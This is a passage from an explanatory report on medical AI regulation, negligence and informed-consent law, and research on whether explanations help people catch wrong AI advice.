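### How it changes with the user

Decision-support software for patients or their carers is a device under the FDA guidance, no matter how well it explains its advice. The FDA's example is a program that helps people with diabetes calculate an insulin dose before a meal.

Case C is less clear than the insulin program because the legal definition depends on the use the developer intends. The company behind a general chatbot can argue that it never intended it for medical decisions.

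### Failing leads to regulation, not a ban

Software that fails a criterion can still reach hospitals. It counts as a device, so the FDA can require clearance or approval before sale, though the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk products. US radiologists use mammography software that the FDA has cleared.

In effect, the law provides for either the professional to examine the basis of a recommendation or the regulator to examine the product. The fourth criterion is therefore a reasonable working definition of enough explanation for a professional who has no other assurance.

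Neither route guarantees much by itself. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which can require far less evidence than a trial such as MASAI. Software that meets all four criteria gets no such review, so the professional may be the only check. The fourth criterion concerns whether the software is designed to let clinicians review the basis for its advice, but busy clinicians may not do so.

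### The European rules

Information for users is one of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk software, and being easy to review does not exempt such software from regulation.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover the data and the system's performance for particular groups. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable", so the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require reasons for each recommendation.

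Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. The company must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for that bias between the companies that supply systems and the organisations that use them.

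For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires, besides an explanation, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as policing.

The duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for medical devices may change again before then. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission has proposed making the EU's device laws the main framework for them.

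### When the doctor and the model disagree

Device law governs what information the developer must supply. A doctor who has all of it can still disagree with the model, and if the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was careless.

English law starts from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether either was necessary. The hospital was not negligent, because it had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted.

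*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. A child died after a doctor did not put a tube into his airway to help him breathe. The House of Lords held that judges can reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis, but it found the opinion in this case reasonable and ruled for the health authority.

Under these rulings, a doctor who ignores a model is not negligent if responsible colleagues would also have ignored it for sensible reasons. *Bolitho* requires those reasons to be logical, so "we have never used it" may eventually fail if a model clearly catches cancers that doctors miss.

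### Berz's two stages of transparency

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies these cases to AI and distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Pre-deployment transparency is what a doctor can learn about a tool before using it, such as its intended scope, the source of its data and its known limits. For post-deployment interpretability, the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool gave a particular recommendation, but doesn't need access to the whole algorithm.

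According to Berz, a doctor's duty depends on both stages and on whether a trusted institution supports the tool. The main such institution in England is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology.

| Situation | What the doctor may or must do |
|---|---|
| The tool lacks regulatory approval, or the patient is outside its intended use | Must not rely on it |
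| The tool is approved and suitable, but no institution has endorsed it | May use it, but need not |
| An institution has endorsed it, and its scope, data and limits are known | Must normally use it or explain why not |
| The doctor can also understand the particular output | Must take it seriously and justify departing from it |
| The output conflicts with clinical signs, or has no visible rationale and the stakes are grave | Must not follow it blindly, and may have to investigate further |

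A doctor can justify not using an endorsed tool if it was unavailable, the patient refused it, or there is evidence that it works badly for similar patients, but general unease is not enough. Berz also accepts that a doctor may act on an output without understanding how the model reached it, if an examination, scan or laboratory test independently confirms the output. A practical check can therefore replace an explanation.

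Berz's framework is a proposal, and no English court has adopted it. At present, English doctors have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

An output can be hard to interpret even when the doctor knows how accurate the tool is. Berz describes a breast cancer test for women with no symptoms, 1% of whom have the disease. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it will flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without. So only about 9% of flagged women (9 of 98) have cancer, although a doctor might easily assume 90%.

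Berz suggests that a screen should show more than a "malignancy risk" of 0.72. It could also show the features behind the estimate (such as the lump's size and growth), the estimate's uncertainty, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on explanation tools. Berz recommends heat maps and similar methods, and suggests that a doctor who ignores a conflict between a heat map and the diagnosis may be liable. But heat maps have the weaknesses described earlier, so a court that treated one as the model's reasons could blame a doctor for ignoring something meaningless. The information about scope, data and uncertainty is a stronger part of the proposal because people can test it.

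### Whether better accuracy creates a duty to follow

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, "malpractice law will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas. They also warned that if doctors must defer to the model, they may lose their own diagnostic skills, and then nobody will notice when a change in patients makes the model worse.

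The accuracy evidence has become much stronger since then. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. It works through a case step by step, with several AI "doctors" proposing diagnoses, debating them and weighing the value of each test against its cost. The results appear in 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report:

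| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| Cases based on US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

The estimated cost of the tests was also a half to a third of the usual cost.

These differences are large, but they don't settle what a specialist should do. The doctors in the study were generalists, and the same report includes the criticism that hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulated, so nobody had to examine a confused patient or find a missing record. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

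Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Harvard and the same Boston hospital, in which another AI model diagnosed real patients better than doctors did. The article describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the drug isn't working, while the AI finds signs of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggests lupus as the cause. A doctor could check this suggestion by reading the same records and ordering tests, so ignoring it would be hard to defend.

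Berz gives several reasons why better average accuracy should not by itself create a duty. A model that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. It may also be less accurate than its average for patients who have rare conditions or belong to groups that the training data barely cover. And doctors can improve results even when a model is better than most of them. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models beat 85% of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better still because people and AI made different mistakes.

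The first reason is easy to abuse, since many doctors like to think they are better than average. To check it, a hospital would need to compare a doctor's past diagnoses with the model's on the same patients.

An example shows when overriding a better model helps. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question for 100 patients. They are both right about 75 patients and both wrong about 5. They disagree about the other 20, where the model is right about 15 and the doctor about 5.

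- If the doctor always follows the model, 90 answers are right.
- If the doctor never follows it, 80 are right.
- If the doctor overrides it in 8 of the 20 disagreements chosen at random, about 86 are right.
- If the doctor overrides it in 8 disagreements and is right in 5 of them, 92 are right.

The doctor improves on the model only if more than half of the overrides are right. Information about the recommendation is valuable if it helps the doctor pick out the cases where an override would be right. If it doesn't, the doctor has a strong reason to follow the model on this kind of question, especially when the model has a good record on similar patients. Berz's rule would still let the doctor override the model if its output couldn't be interpreted, and some patients would be worse off as a result.

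### How jurors judge doctors

In the United States, doctors are usually not liable for malpractice if they follow the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do. If an AI correctly recommends an unusual drug but the doctor prescribes the usual one and the patient is harmed, the doctor will probably not be liable. If the AI's recommendation is wrong and the doctor harms the patient by following it, the doctor probably will be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

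Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer studied how jurors might judge a doctor who received advice from an AI. They gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four descriptions, in which the advice was either standard or unusual and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. In every case, the doctor's decision harmed the patient. People generally thought a doctor who followed the standard of care had acted reasonably, but they were also fairly lenient towards one who accepted the AI's unusual advice. They were less sure that a doctor who rejected such advice had acted reasonably.

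Rejecting advice can look worse when the AI turns out to have been right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described to mock jurors a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. More jurors sided with the patient when the AI had spotted the problem than when it had also missed it.

These experiments measure first reactions to short descriptions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and many cases settle or end with a judge's ruling before they reach a jury. The results matter even less in England, where judges decide almost all negligence cases without a jury. But US doctors who expect jurors to punish them for overruling a correct AI may follow it even when they have good reasons not to.

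### Recording a disagreement

Hospitals can decide in advance what happens when a doctor and a model disagree. Berz suggests a second medical opinion for high-stakes decisions, such as those in cancer care, and standing panels with expertise in medicine, data science, law and ethics. A second opinion takes time, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the treatment can wait.

In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out noise tests that the law required. The court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer was responsible for the missing measurements. Berz argues that a hospital could be treated the same way if it had a duty to keep a model's output and failed to. Courts are less likely to favour the other side's evidence in this way if nobody had a duty to keep the record.

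A useful note would include the model's version, its inputs and recommendation, and the doctor's reason for accepting or rejecting it. If the doctor rejects a blood-thinner dose, for example, one line giving the patient's age, weight and creatinine level would be enough for another doctor to check the decision.

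## What patients must be told, and why new treatments require more

A note in the hospital record helps other doctors check a decision, but the patient usually has to decide based on a conversation with the doctor. The law of informed consent, which courts developed for operations, drugs and radiation, governs what the doctor must disclose in that conversation. The rulings on new treatments are the most useful for AI, because they deal with doctors who did not yet know how often something went wrong.

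As Cohen sets out, a US patient who sues for lack of informed consent generally has to show that:

1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the law required them to disclose.
2. The risk came about.
3. The patient, or a sensible person in the patient's position, would have refused the treatment if told.
4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused the doctor.

Courts disagree mainly about how much a doctor has to disclose. About half of US states require doctors to disclose what doctors would normally tell a patient, and the other half require them to disclose what a patient would need to know. Some states apply the duty only to surgery and other invasive procedures, so in those states it would not cover a doctor who uses software to choose which patients to offer a preventive drug.

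### What a reasonable doctor would disclose

In May 1955, Irma Natanson had a breast removed because of cancer. As a precaution, her surgeon sent her for radioactive cobalt treatment, which was then fairly new. She later sued because skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest had been destroyed. Her radiologist, John Kline, testified that he knew he was "taking a chance", but nothing in the trial record showed that he had told her of any danger.

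In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), included in Open Casebook's *Legal Foundations*, the Kansas Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that Kline should have told Natanson the probable consequences of the treatment and the dangers he knew about. If he had not obtained her informed consent, he was liable even if he had treated her skilfully.

The court limited this duty to what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. Natanson's lawyers had wanted the jury to hear that a doctor must disclose every known hazard, but the judges thought that was too broad, since a full list of remote risks could frighten a patient out of a low-risk operation.

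Natanson's surgeon had told her and her husband that cobalt was new and much more powerful than X-rays. The court accepted that a jury might find she had understood the danger, in which case Kline's silence would not have caused her injury. But telling a patient that a treatment is new and more powerful does little to warn her that it can destroy bone.

The Kansas standard doesn't work well for new technology. Cohen points out that nobody can say what doctors customarily disclose about a tool that few of them have used. The closest comparison is with older computer aids, and Cohen's impression is that few doctors mention those to patients. A standard based on custom therefore probably won't require doctors to mention AI, at least for now.

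### What a reasonable patient would want to know

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a young man had surgery for back pain without being warned that it could paralyse him. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that doctors' customs cannot determine how much patients must be told, because the decision about treatment belongs to the patient. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding whether to have the treatment.

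Canada's Supreme Court moved in the same direction in two rulings in 1980. According to *Informed consent and the disclosure of risks of treatment*, the court held that medical evidence alone does not settle what a doctor must disclose. The doctor must describe the treatment, its gravity and any material, special or unusual risks, and give reasonable answers to the patient's specific questions.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Mothers with diabetes had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because the risk of serious harm to the baby was much smaller and she thought most women who were told would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was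 born with severe disabilities.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. Under its test, a risk also counts as material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant, even if most people would not. For example, a singer may care a great deal about a small risk of a hoarse voice.

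*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the duty to discuss alternatives. A cardiologist had not offered ibuprofen or a similar drug to a man with suspected inflammation around the heart, because she did not think it appropriate when he had no pain. He died soon afterwards. The UK Supreme Court held that she did not have to mention the drug if a responsible body of doctors would agree that it was not a reasonable option. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor properly judges that four are reasonable, the doctor must discuss all four, not only the preferred one.

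The same reasoning should apply when software suggests the options. If it lists ten plans for the patient in case B, the specialist has to discuss those that are medically reasonable. A computer's proposal is not in itself a reason to discuss a plan or to leave it out.

### Risks and alternatives, not mechanisms

Most US courts that apply the patient-based test focus on the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what happens if the patient does nothing. They don't require doctors to explain how a treatment works, and doctors don't usually explain how aspirin works when they prescribe it. The Kansas judges described the cobalt machine at length, including its forty-inch concrete walls, but only to show that patients could not be expected to guess the danger, and they did not suggest that Natanson needed to understand gamma rays.

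Courts also don't require separate consent for every tool. Cohen mentions a Pennsylvania ruling that an obstetrician needs no special consent to use forceps, because they are just a means of carrying out the delivery the patient has agreed to.

These rulings give patients little basis for demanding an explanation of how a model works, but opacity can still affect consent indirectly. In Cohen's example of the patient with prostate cancer, the physician can describe the risks of surgery without the software, but may not be able to explain its expected benefit over active surveillance for this patient, because that judgement came from the model. If the physician can't say how large the benefit is or how certain it is, the patient lacks information that courts require.

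### What doctors must disclose about new treatments

The duty is strictest in research. In *Halushka v. University of Saskatchewan* (1965), a student agreed to join a medical experiment for $50. The researchers told him the test was safe. They did not tell him that it involved an anaesthetic they had never used before, or that they would push the tube in his arm as far as his heart. His heart stopped, and he was unconscious for four days.

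The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal held that a research subject is entitled to a "full and frank" disclosure of all the facts, probabilities and opinions that a reasonable person would consider. A doctor may have reason to hold back a frightening detail from a patient who needs treatment, but a researcher does not, because the subject does not need the experiment.

A treatment can also be experimental when the doctor is trying to help the patient. The North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Estrada v. Jaques* (1984) concerned Michael Estrada, a tavern worker shot in the knee by a customer. A weak spot later developed in the wall of an artery. His surgeons offered him either standard surgery or a newer procedure in which radiologists would block the artery with a small steel coil. They explained the risks of the surgery, but the only risk they mentioned for the coil was that it might not work. Estrada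 chose the coil and signed a consent form. His lower leg lost its blood supply, and surgeons amputated it the next day.

The hospital staff knew very little about using coils in this kind of artery. Their knowledge came from one medical article and one radiologist's experience, which apparently included a single earlier operation. A state law required doctors to give patients a general understanding of the "usual and most frequent risks" of recognised procedures. The court reasoned that nobody can know the most frequent risks of an experimental procedure, so the doctor must disclose three things instead:

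- that the procedure is experimental
- its known or most likely risks
- the uncertainty about its other risks.

The ruling overturned a decision in the surgeons' favour so that the claim could go to trial. It did not establish that they were negligent.

The judges thought it unsurprising that Estrada chose the coil, given what he had heard. He was told a full list of dangers for standard surgery, because surgeons had done it many times, but almost none for the coil, because they had little experience with it. A new AI tool can likewise look safe because nobody has yet counted its mistakes.

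A new method can require extra disclosure without being an experiment in the *Halushka* sense. In *Zimmer v. Ringrose* (1981), an Alberta doctor sterilised a woman by applying silver nitrate to her fallopian tubes, and she later became pregnant. In a passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, the court calls the method experimental only in the sense that it was new and relatively untried. It declined to apply the research standard because treating every new technique as an experiment would discourage medical progress. The doctor still should have told her that the profession had not generally accepted the method, and how it compared with established ones. But she lost on this point because the court thought a reasonable woman in her position would have chosen the method anyway to avoid a hospital stay.

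England's High Court took a similar approach in *Mills v Oxford University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2019). A surgeon had used an endoscope to remove a man's brain tumour through a small opening, and the operation caused serious brain damage. The court held that the surgeon should have explained that this technique was not standard, that a standard one was available, and how the risks and benefits of the two compared.

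A Utah ruling that Cohen cites is the closest to AI because it involved unfamiliar equipment. A badly injured child in intensive care needed a ventilator while staff moved him to another floor for a scan. The hospital had no portable ventilator of its own, so staff used one that was there for a sales demonstration. It failed, and he died soon afterwards. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), the Utah Court of Appeals held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. Few courts seem to have followed the ruling, but its reasoning would fit a hospital that installs an AI model nobody has tested on its patients.

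When applying these cases to AI, it matters whether the treatment is new or only the adviser is. If the software in case B proposes a combination of drugs that almost nobody has taken, *Estrada* and *Mills* require the specialist to tell the patient so, just as if a colleague had proposed it. If a new model recommends a standard operation, the risks of the operation are well known, but nobody knows how often the model recommends it for the wrong patients. No court has clearly decided whether a doctor must disclose that uncertainty.

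### Three analogies for AI

Cohen first considers whether AI is just one more input to a doctor's thinking. Doctors may draw on half-remembered lectures, recent journal articles and their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list these. On this view, they need not mention AI either. Cohen then tests three kinds of case that might support the opposite view.

**An inexperienced doctor.** In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a woman asked her surgeon how often he had operated on aneurysms like hers. He said dozens of times, although her aneurysm was of a more difficult kind than those he had treated. The operation left her quadriplegic. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his limited experience material. This analogy might fit AI that lets a general doctor do a specialist's work, such as IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease in a primary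 care clinic without a clinician interpreting the image. But most courts have rejected the Wisconsin view and hold that only information about the procedure itself is material.

In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest court required a doctor to obtain the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation.

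Cohen thinks this analogy is the best for arguing that doctors must disclose their use of AI. The analogy works well when staff automatically adopt the model's recommendation, but badly when a doctor weighs it against other evidence. Both rulings concern surgery, where patients expect a particular surgeon to operate. Patients may have weaker expectations about who helps to form a recommendation.

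In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without disclosing that he planned to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests that may affect medical judgement. A similar conflict can arise when a hospital chooses software to save money. Otherwise the analogy is poor, because hospitals usually adopt AI to improve care, which patients also want.

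### When Cohen would expect disclosure

Cohen concludes that present US law does not generally require doctors to tell patients that AI helped to form a recommendation. A claim becomes more plausible in a few situations:

- The patient asks how the doctor reached the recommendation, and the doctor gives a misleading answer.
- The model largely makes the decision.
- The hospital uses the model for a purpose that may conflict with the patient's health, such as cutting costs.
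- The doctor has no good reason to believe that the model is accurate.

Cohen illustrates the importance of accuracy with a doctor who chooses treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. A reasonable patient would want to know this, because the doctor has no good reason to rely on the toy. The argument for track records also determines when the patient should be told.

If courts or legislatures changed the law, Cohen would favour disclosure when the doctor lacks such a reason, and also when a hospital's policy or an insurer's payment rules make it hard to disregard the model. The second condition makes sense because patients usually assume that their doctor was free to recommend something else.

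Cohen also considers a model trained on too few African-American women. A hospital might reasonably use it for these patients if it still did better than the alternative. Cohen suggests telling them about the gap in the training data, much as a doctor would tell a dying patient that a drug has worked for a different cancer but has hardly been tried for theirs. This resembles *Estrada*, since the model may be well established for most patients and nearly experimental for some.

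A patient may lose in court even if the doctor should have disclosed the use of AI. Suppose a model wrongly recommends surgery and the patient suffers a complication. The patient has to convince the court that they would have refused the surgery if they had known about the model. That is difficult if the doctor also recommended the surgery and warned of the complication beforehand.

### What patients want to know

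Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, think that the use of AI may be material to many patients. Doctors rarely mention other decision aids, such as automatic readers of heart tracings, but patients seem to see AI differently. In recent US surveys, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of the article, also titled *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), their advice to hospitals focuses on tools that a person oversees, because autonomous AI is rare in health care.

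The survey figures show that people care, but materiality depends on whether the information would matter in deciding about a treatment. Cohen proposes a better test, in which people get the same recommendation with and without a mention of AI, to see whether they accept it equally often. The answer would probably change as AI becomes more familiar, and the test would not settle whether a reasonable person should share the average person's worries.

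Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one US network for *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*. In a survey before the interviews, participants agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (an average of 4.48 out of 5). They were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33) and firmly rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38).

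Stein and colleagues propose three levels of communication:

| Level | What happens | Which AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The hospital gives written notice, for example on its website | Reliable, low-risk systems, which they think are the majority |
| Assent | Staff tell the patient, who can agree or refuse | Intermediate-risk systems, such as software that records a consultation and writes the notes |
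| Informed consent | The doctor discusses risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient decides | High-risk systems, including autonomous ones and those that staff tend to follow without checking |

Stein and colleagues would require a full consent discussion when a patient refuses a chatbot shown to improve treatment for depression, because the patient might do worse without it. A patient loses nothing by refusing the note-taking software, since the doctor can write the notes.

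They put reliability ahead of explainability. A very reliable system might need only assent even when the clinical stakes are high, while an unreliable one would need consent. This is sensible, but consent can't make an unreliable tool suitable. A hospital that knows a tool is often wrong should first decide whether to use it at all.

The levels are also mostly the researchers' own design. The participants were 95% white and 81% had a degree, and people who join hospital advisory councils are unlikely to be typical patients. The interviews are better evidence that some engaged patients want to be told about AI than of exactly where the boundaries between levels should go.

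### Whether to mention a disagreement

Stein and colleagues think a doctor who overrules a model does not need to tell the patient, because patients expect their doctor to have the final say. They add that doctors already settle conflicts between scans and blood tests without telling the patient about each one.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) think a doctor should not silently discard a model's output. If the model's advice, the doctor's view and the patient's wishes all differ, the patient's informed choice should decide among the clinically reasonable options.

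The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the model's reading of a blood test is wrong, the doctor can correct it, and telling the patient about the error would not be useful. If the model recommends surveillance and the doctor prefers surgery, and both are reasonable, *Montgomery* already requires the doctor to discuss surveillance. The patient then needs the strongest reasons for each option. Whether the patient also needs to know that a model recommended one of them depends on how good the model is.

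### Laws that require a notice

Some legislatures have required disclosure of AI use before courts have decided whether it is material. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output and tell patients they use it. A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026 and requires providers to disclose AI used in a patient's treatment by the day the treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This duty appears in a section about government agencies, so it is less clear how far it binds private clinics.

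In Italy, Article 7 of Law 132/2025 gives patients a right to know when AI is used in their care, according to Santangelo and colleagues. This right covers case A, where the patient never sees the software. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act generally requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This duty has applied since August 2026 and covers the chatbot in case C.

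These duties are easier to enforce than consent law because the patient does not have to prove that a reasonable person would care. But a clinic can meet them without disclosing how accurate the system is.

Santangelo and colleagues think a useful disclosure would also cover the system's purpose, its role alongside the clinician, its important limits, the alternatives, the possibility of error, who oversees the system and what happens to the data. They would not require a separate form for every background algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement to a treatment from agreement to the use of personal data. A signed privacy form therefore does not show that the patient knew what part AI played in the recommendation.

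### A notice without any information about reliability

If a clinic tells a woman, "We use AI to help read mammograms," she still doesn't know whether the AI makes a missed cancer more or less likely, so the statement gives her no reason to accept or refuse the screening. The Natansons were in a similar position, because they knew that cobalt treatment was new but hadn't been told its risks.

Such a notice still lets the patient object to AI for her own reasons, such as privacy, and ask questions. In Canada the doctor would have to answer them reasonably, and in the United States a misleading answer would give her a stronger legal claim than silence would. Cohen adds that having to disclose a tool may make hospitals choose tools more carefully, even if few patients understand the notice.

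A bare notice can also do harm. Suppose a programme screens 70,000 women, finds about one extra cancer for every 700 women, as the Swedish trial did, and lets women choose the usual method instead. If a bare notice led 5% of them (3,500 women) to switch, screening would find about five fewer cancers. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, but the women would not have known they were giving anything up.

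The clinic could write a more useful notice that is not much longer: "Software marks areas of your mammogram for a radiologist to check. In a large Swedish trial, this method found more cancers than two radiologists working without it, and slightly more women were called back for tests." If the trial did not include women with breast implants, their notice would need one more sentence saying so.

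Cohen warns that too much disclosure makes it hard for patients to tell serious risks from trivial ones, and studies have found that most patients do not understand the information they receive. One suggestion is to ask patients first whether they want to know how the doctor reached a recommendation, but Cohen doubts that people can answer without knowing what they would hear. A better solution may be for the doctor to tell patients the one or two facts that could change the decision and leave the rest in a leaflet.

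Sometimes the doctor has no reliability figures to give, because the developer has not published any or nobody has tested the model on similar patients. A bare notice then leaves out the most important fact, which is that the doctor has no such figures. The surgeons in *Estrada* had almost no figures for the steel coil, and the court said they should have told their patient so.

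## When an explanation helps people catch wrong advice

An explanation sometimes helps the person acting on a recommendation find out whether it is wrong, depending on how much work the explanation saves them and whether it makes them better or worse at noticing mistakes. A notice that AI took part in the recommendation doesn't help them do this.

### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose that advice has a probability p of being wrong, that a check would catch a wrong answer with probability d, and that following wrong advice costs L. Someone who never checks expects to lose p × L. Checking costs c, and it still leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from the mistakes it misses. Checking therefore pays when

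c < p × d × L

For example, an accounts clerk asks a program whether the company has already paid an invoice. The program is wrong 4% of the time, and a wrong answer costs the company £500 on average. By searching the accounts, the clerk would catch 90% of wrong answers, so a search saves the company an average of 0.04 × 0.9 × £500 = £18. If the search takes 40 minutes and the clerk's time costs £30 an hour, it costs £20, so accepting the answer is cheaper.

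An explanation can change this result in different ways.

- **It can lower the cost of checking.** The program gives the number of the ledger entry it relied on. The clerk opens the entry in two minutes, at a cost of £1, so the check is well worth making.
- **It can make the check better.** Suppose a search costs £15 but catches only half of the wrong answers, because the supplier trades under three names and the clerk knows two of them. That search is worth £10, so it doesn't pay. If the program lists the names it looked under, the clerk can spot a missing one and catches 90%. The search is then worth £18.
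- **It can make the check worse.** Suppose a quick look costs £3 and catches half of the wrong answers, so it is worth £10. The program now adds a fluent paragraph on why the invoice must be unpaid. The clerk reads the accounts expecting to agree and catches only one wrong answer in ten. The look is worth £2 and no longer pays.

The explanation in the last example persuades the clerk, and persuasion can also change p. If the paragraph makes the program seem more reliable than it is, the clerk will skip worthwhile checks.

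The formula leaves out the risk that a check leads someone to reject right advice, and people rarely know p. It also assumes that whoever checks bears the loss. The clerk makes the effort to check but the company loses the £500, so a tired clerk may skip a check that the company would want. Similarly, an official may skip a check on a policy that will mostly affect other people.

### The maze experiments

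The idea that people weigh mental effort against its benefits comes from behavioural economics. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applied it to AI advice, and the formula above is a simple version of that account. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed biases in how people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had not saved people any effort.

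In five experiments, 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

- On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced it.
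- Written directions ("left, left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, even on the largest mazes. Following them took about as much effort as solving the maze.
- When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may well be above zero.
- People followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

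In the fifth experiment, participants could give up some pay for the AI's help. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that they valued the help more on harder mazes and valued the highlighted path more than the written directions.

These results are good evidence that the effort required to check an answer matters. However, the explanations were unusually revealing, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and recognising a wall takes no expertise. The flaws in a real program's explanation can be much harder to see.

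### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their view, whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to the decision.

A program that judges whether a review is positive may highlight the words that influenced it most, but the reader still has to judge the review to know whether the program is right. If a program answers a factual question and quotes a sentence from a trusted source, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence.

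Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. They then checked whether people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| | Team beat both | Team did not | Team beat both, but also did so without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

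The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of judgement. A stricter test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

A more recent example comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Courts can grant a default judgment when the other side does not respond to a claim. The AI did better than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, and reviewers who used it generally did better still. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most. It probably helped that they could judge each requirement separately rather than the whole case at once.

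Giving people the evidence itself can also make checking easier. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or to do more research. The AI was right about half of the claims. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

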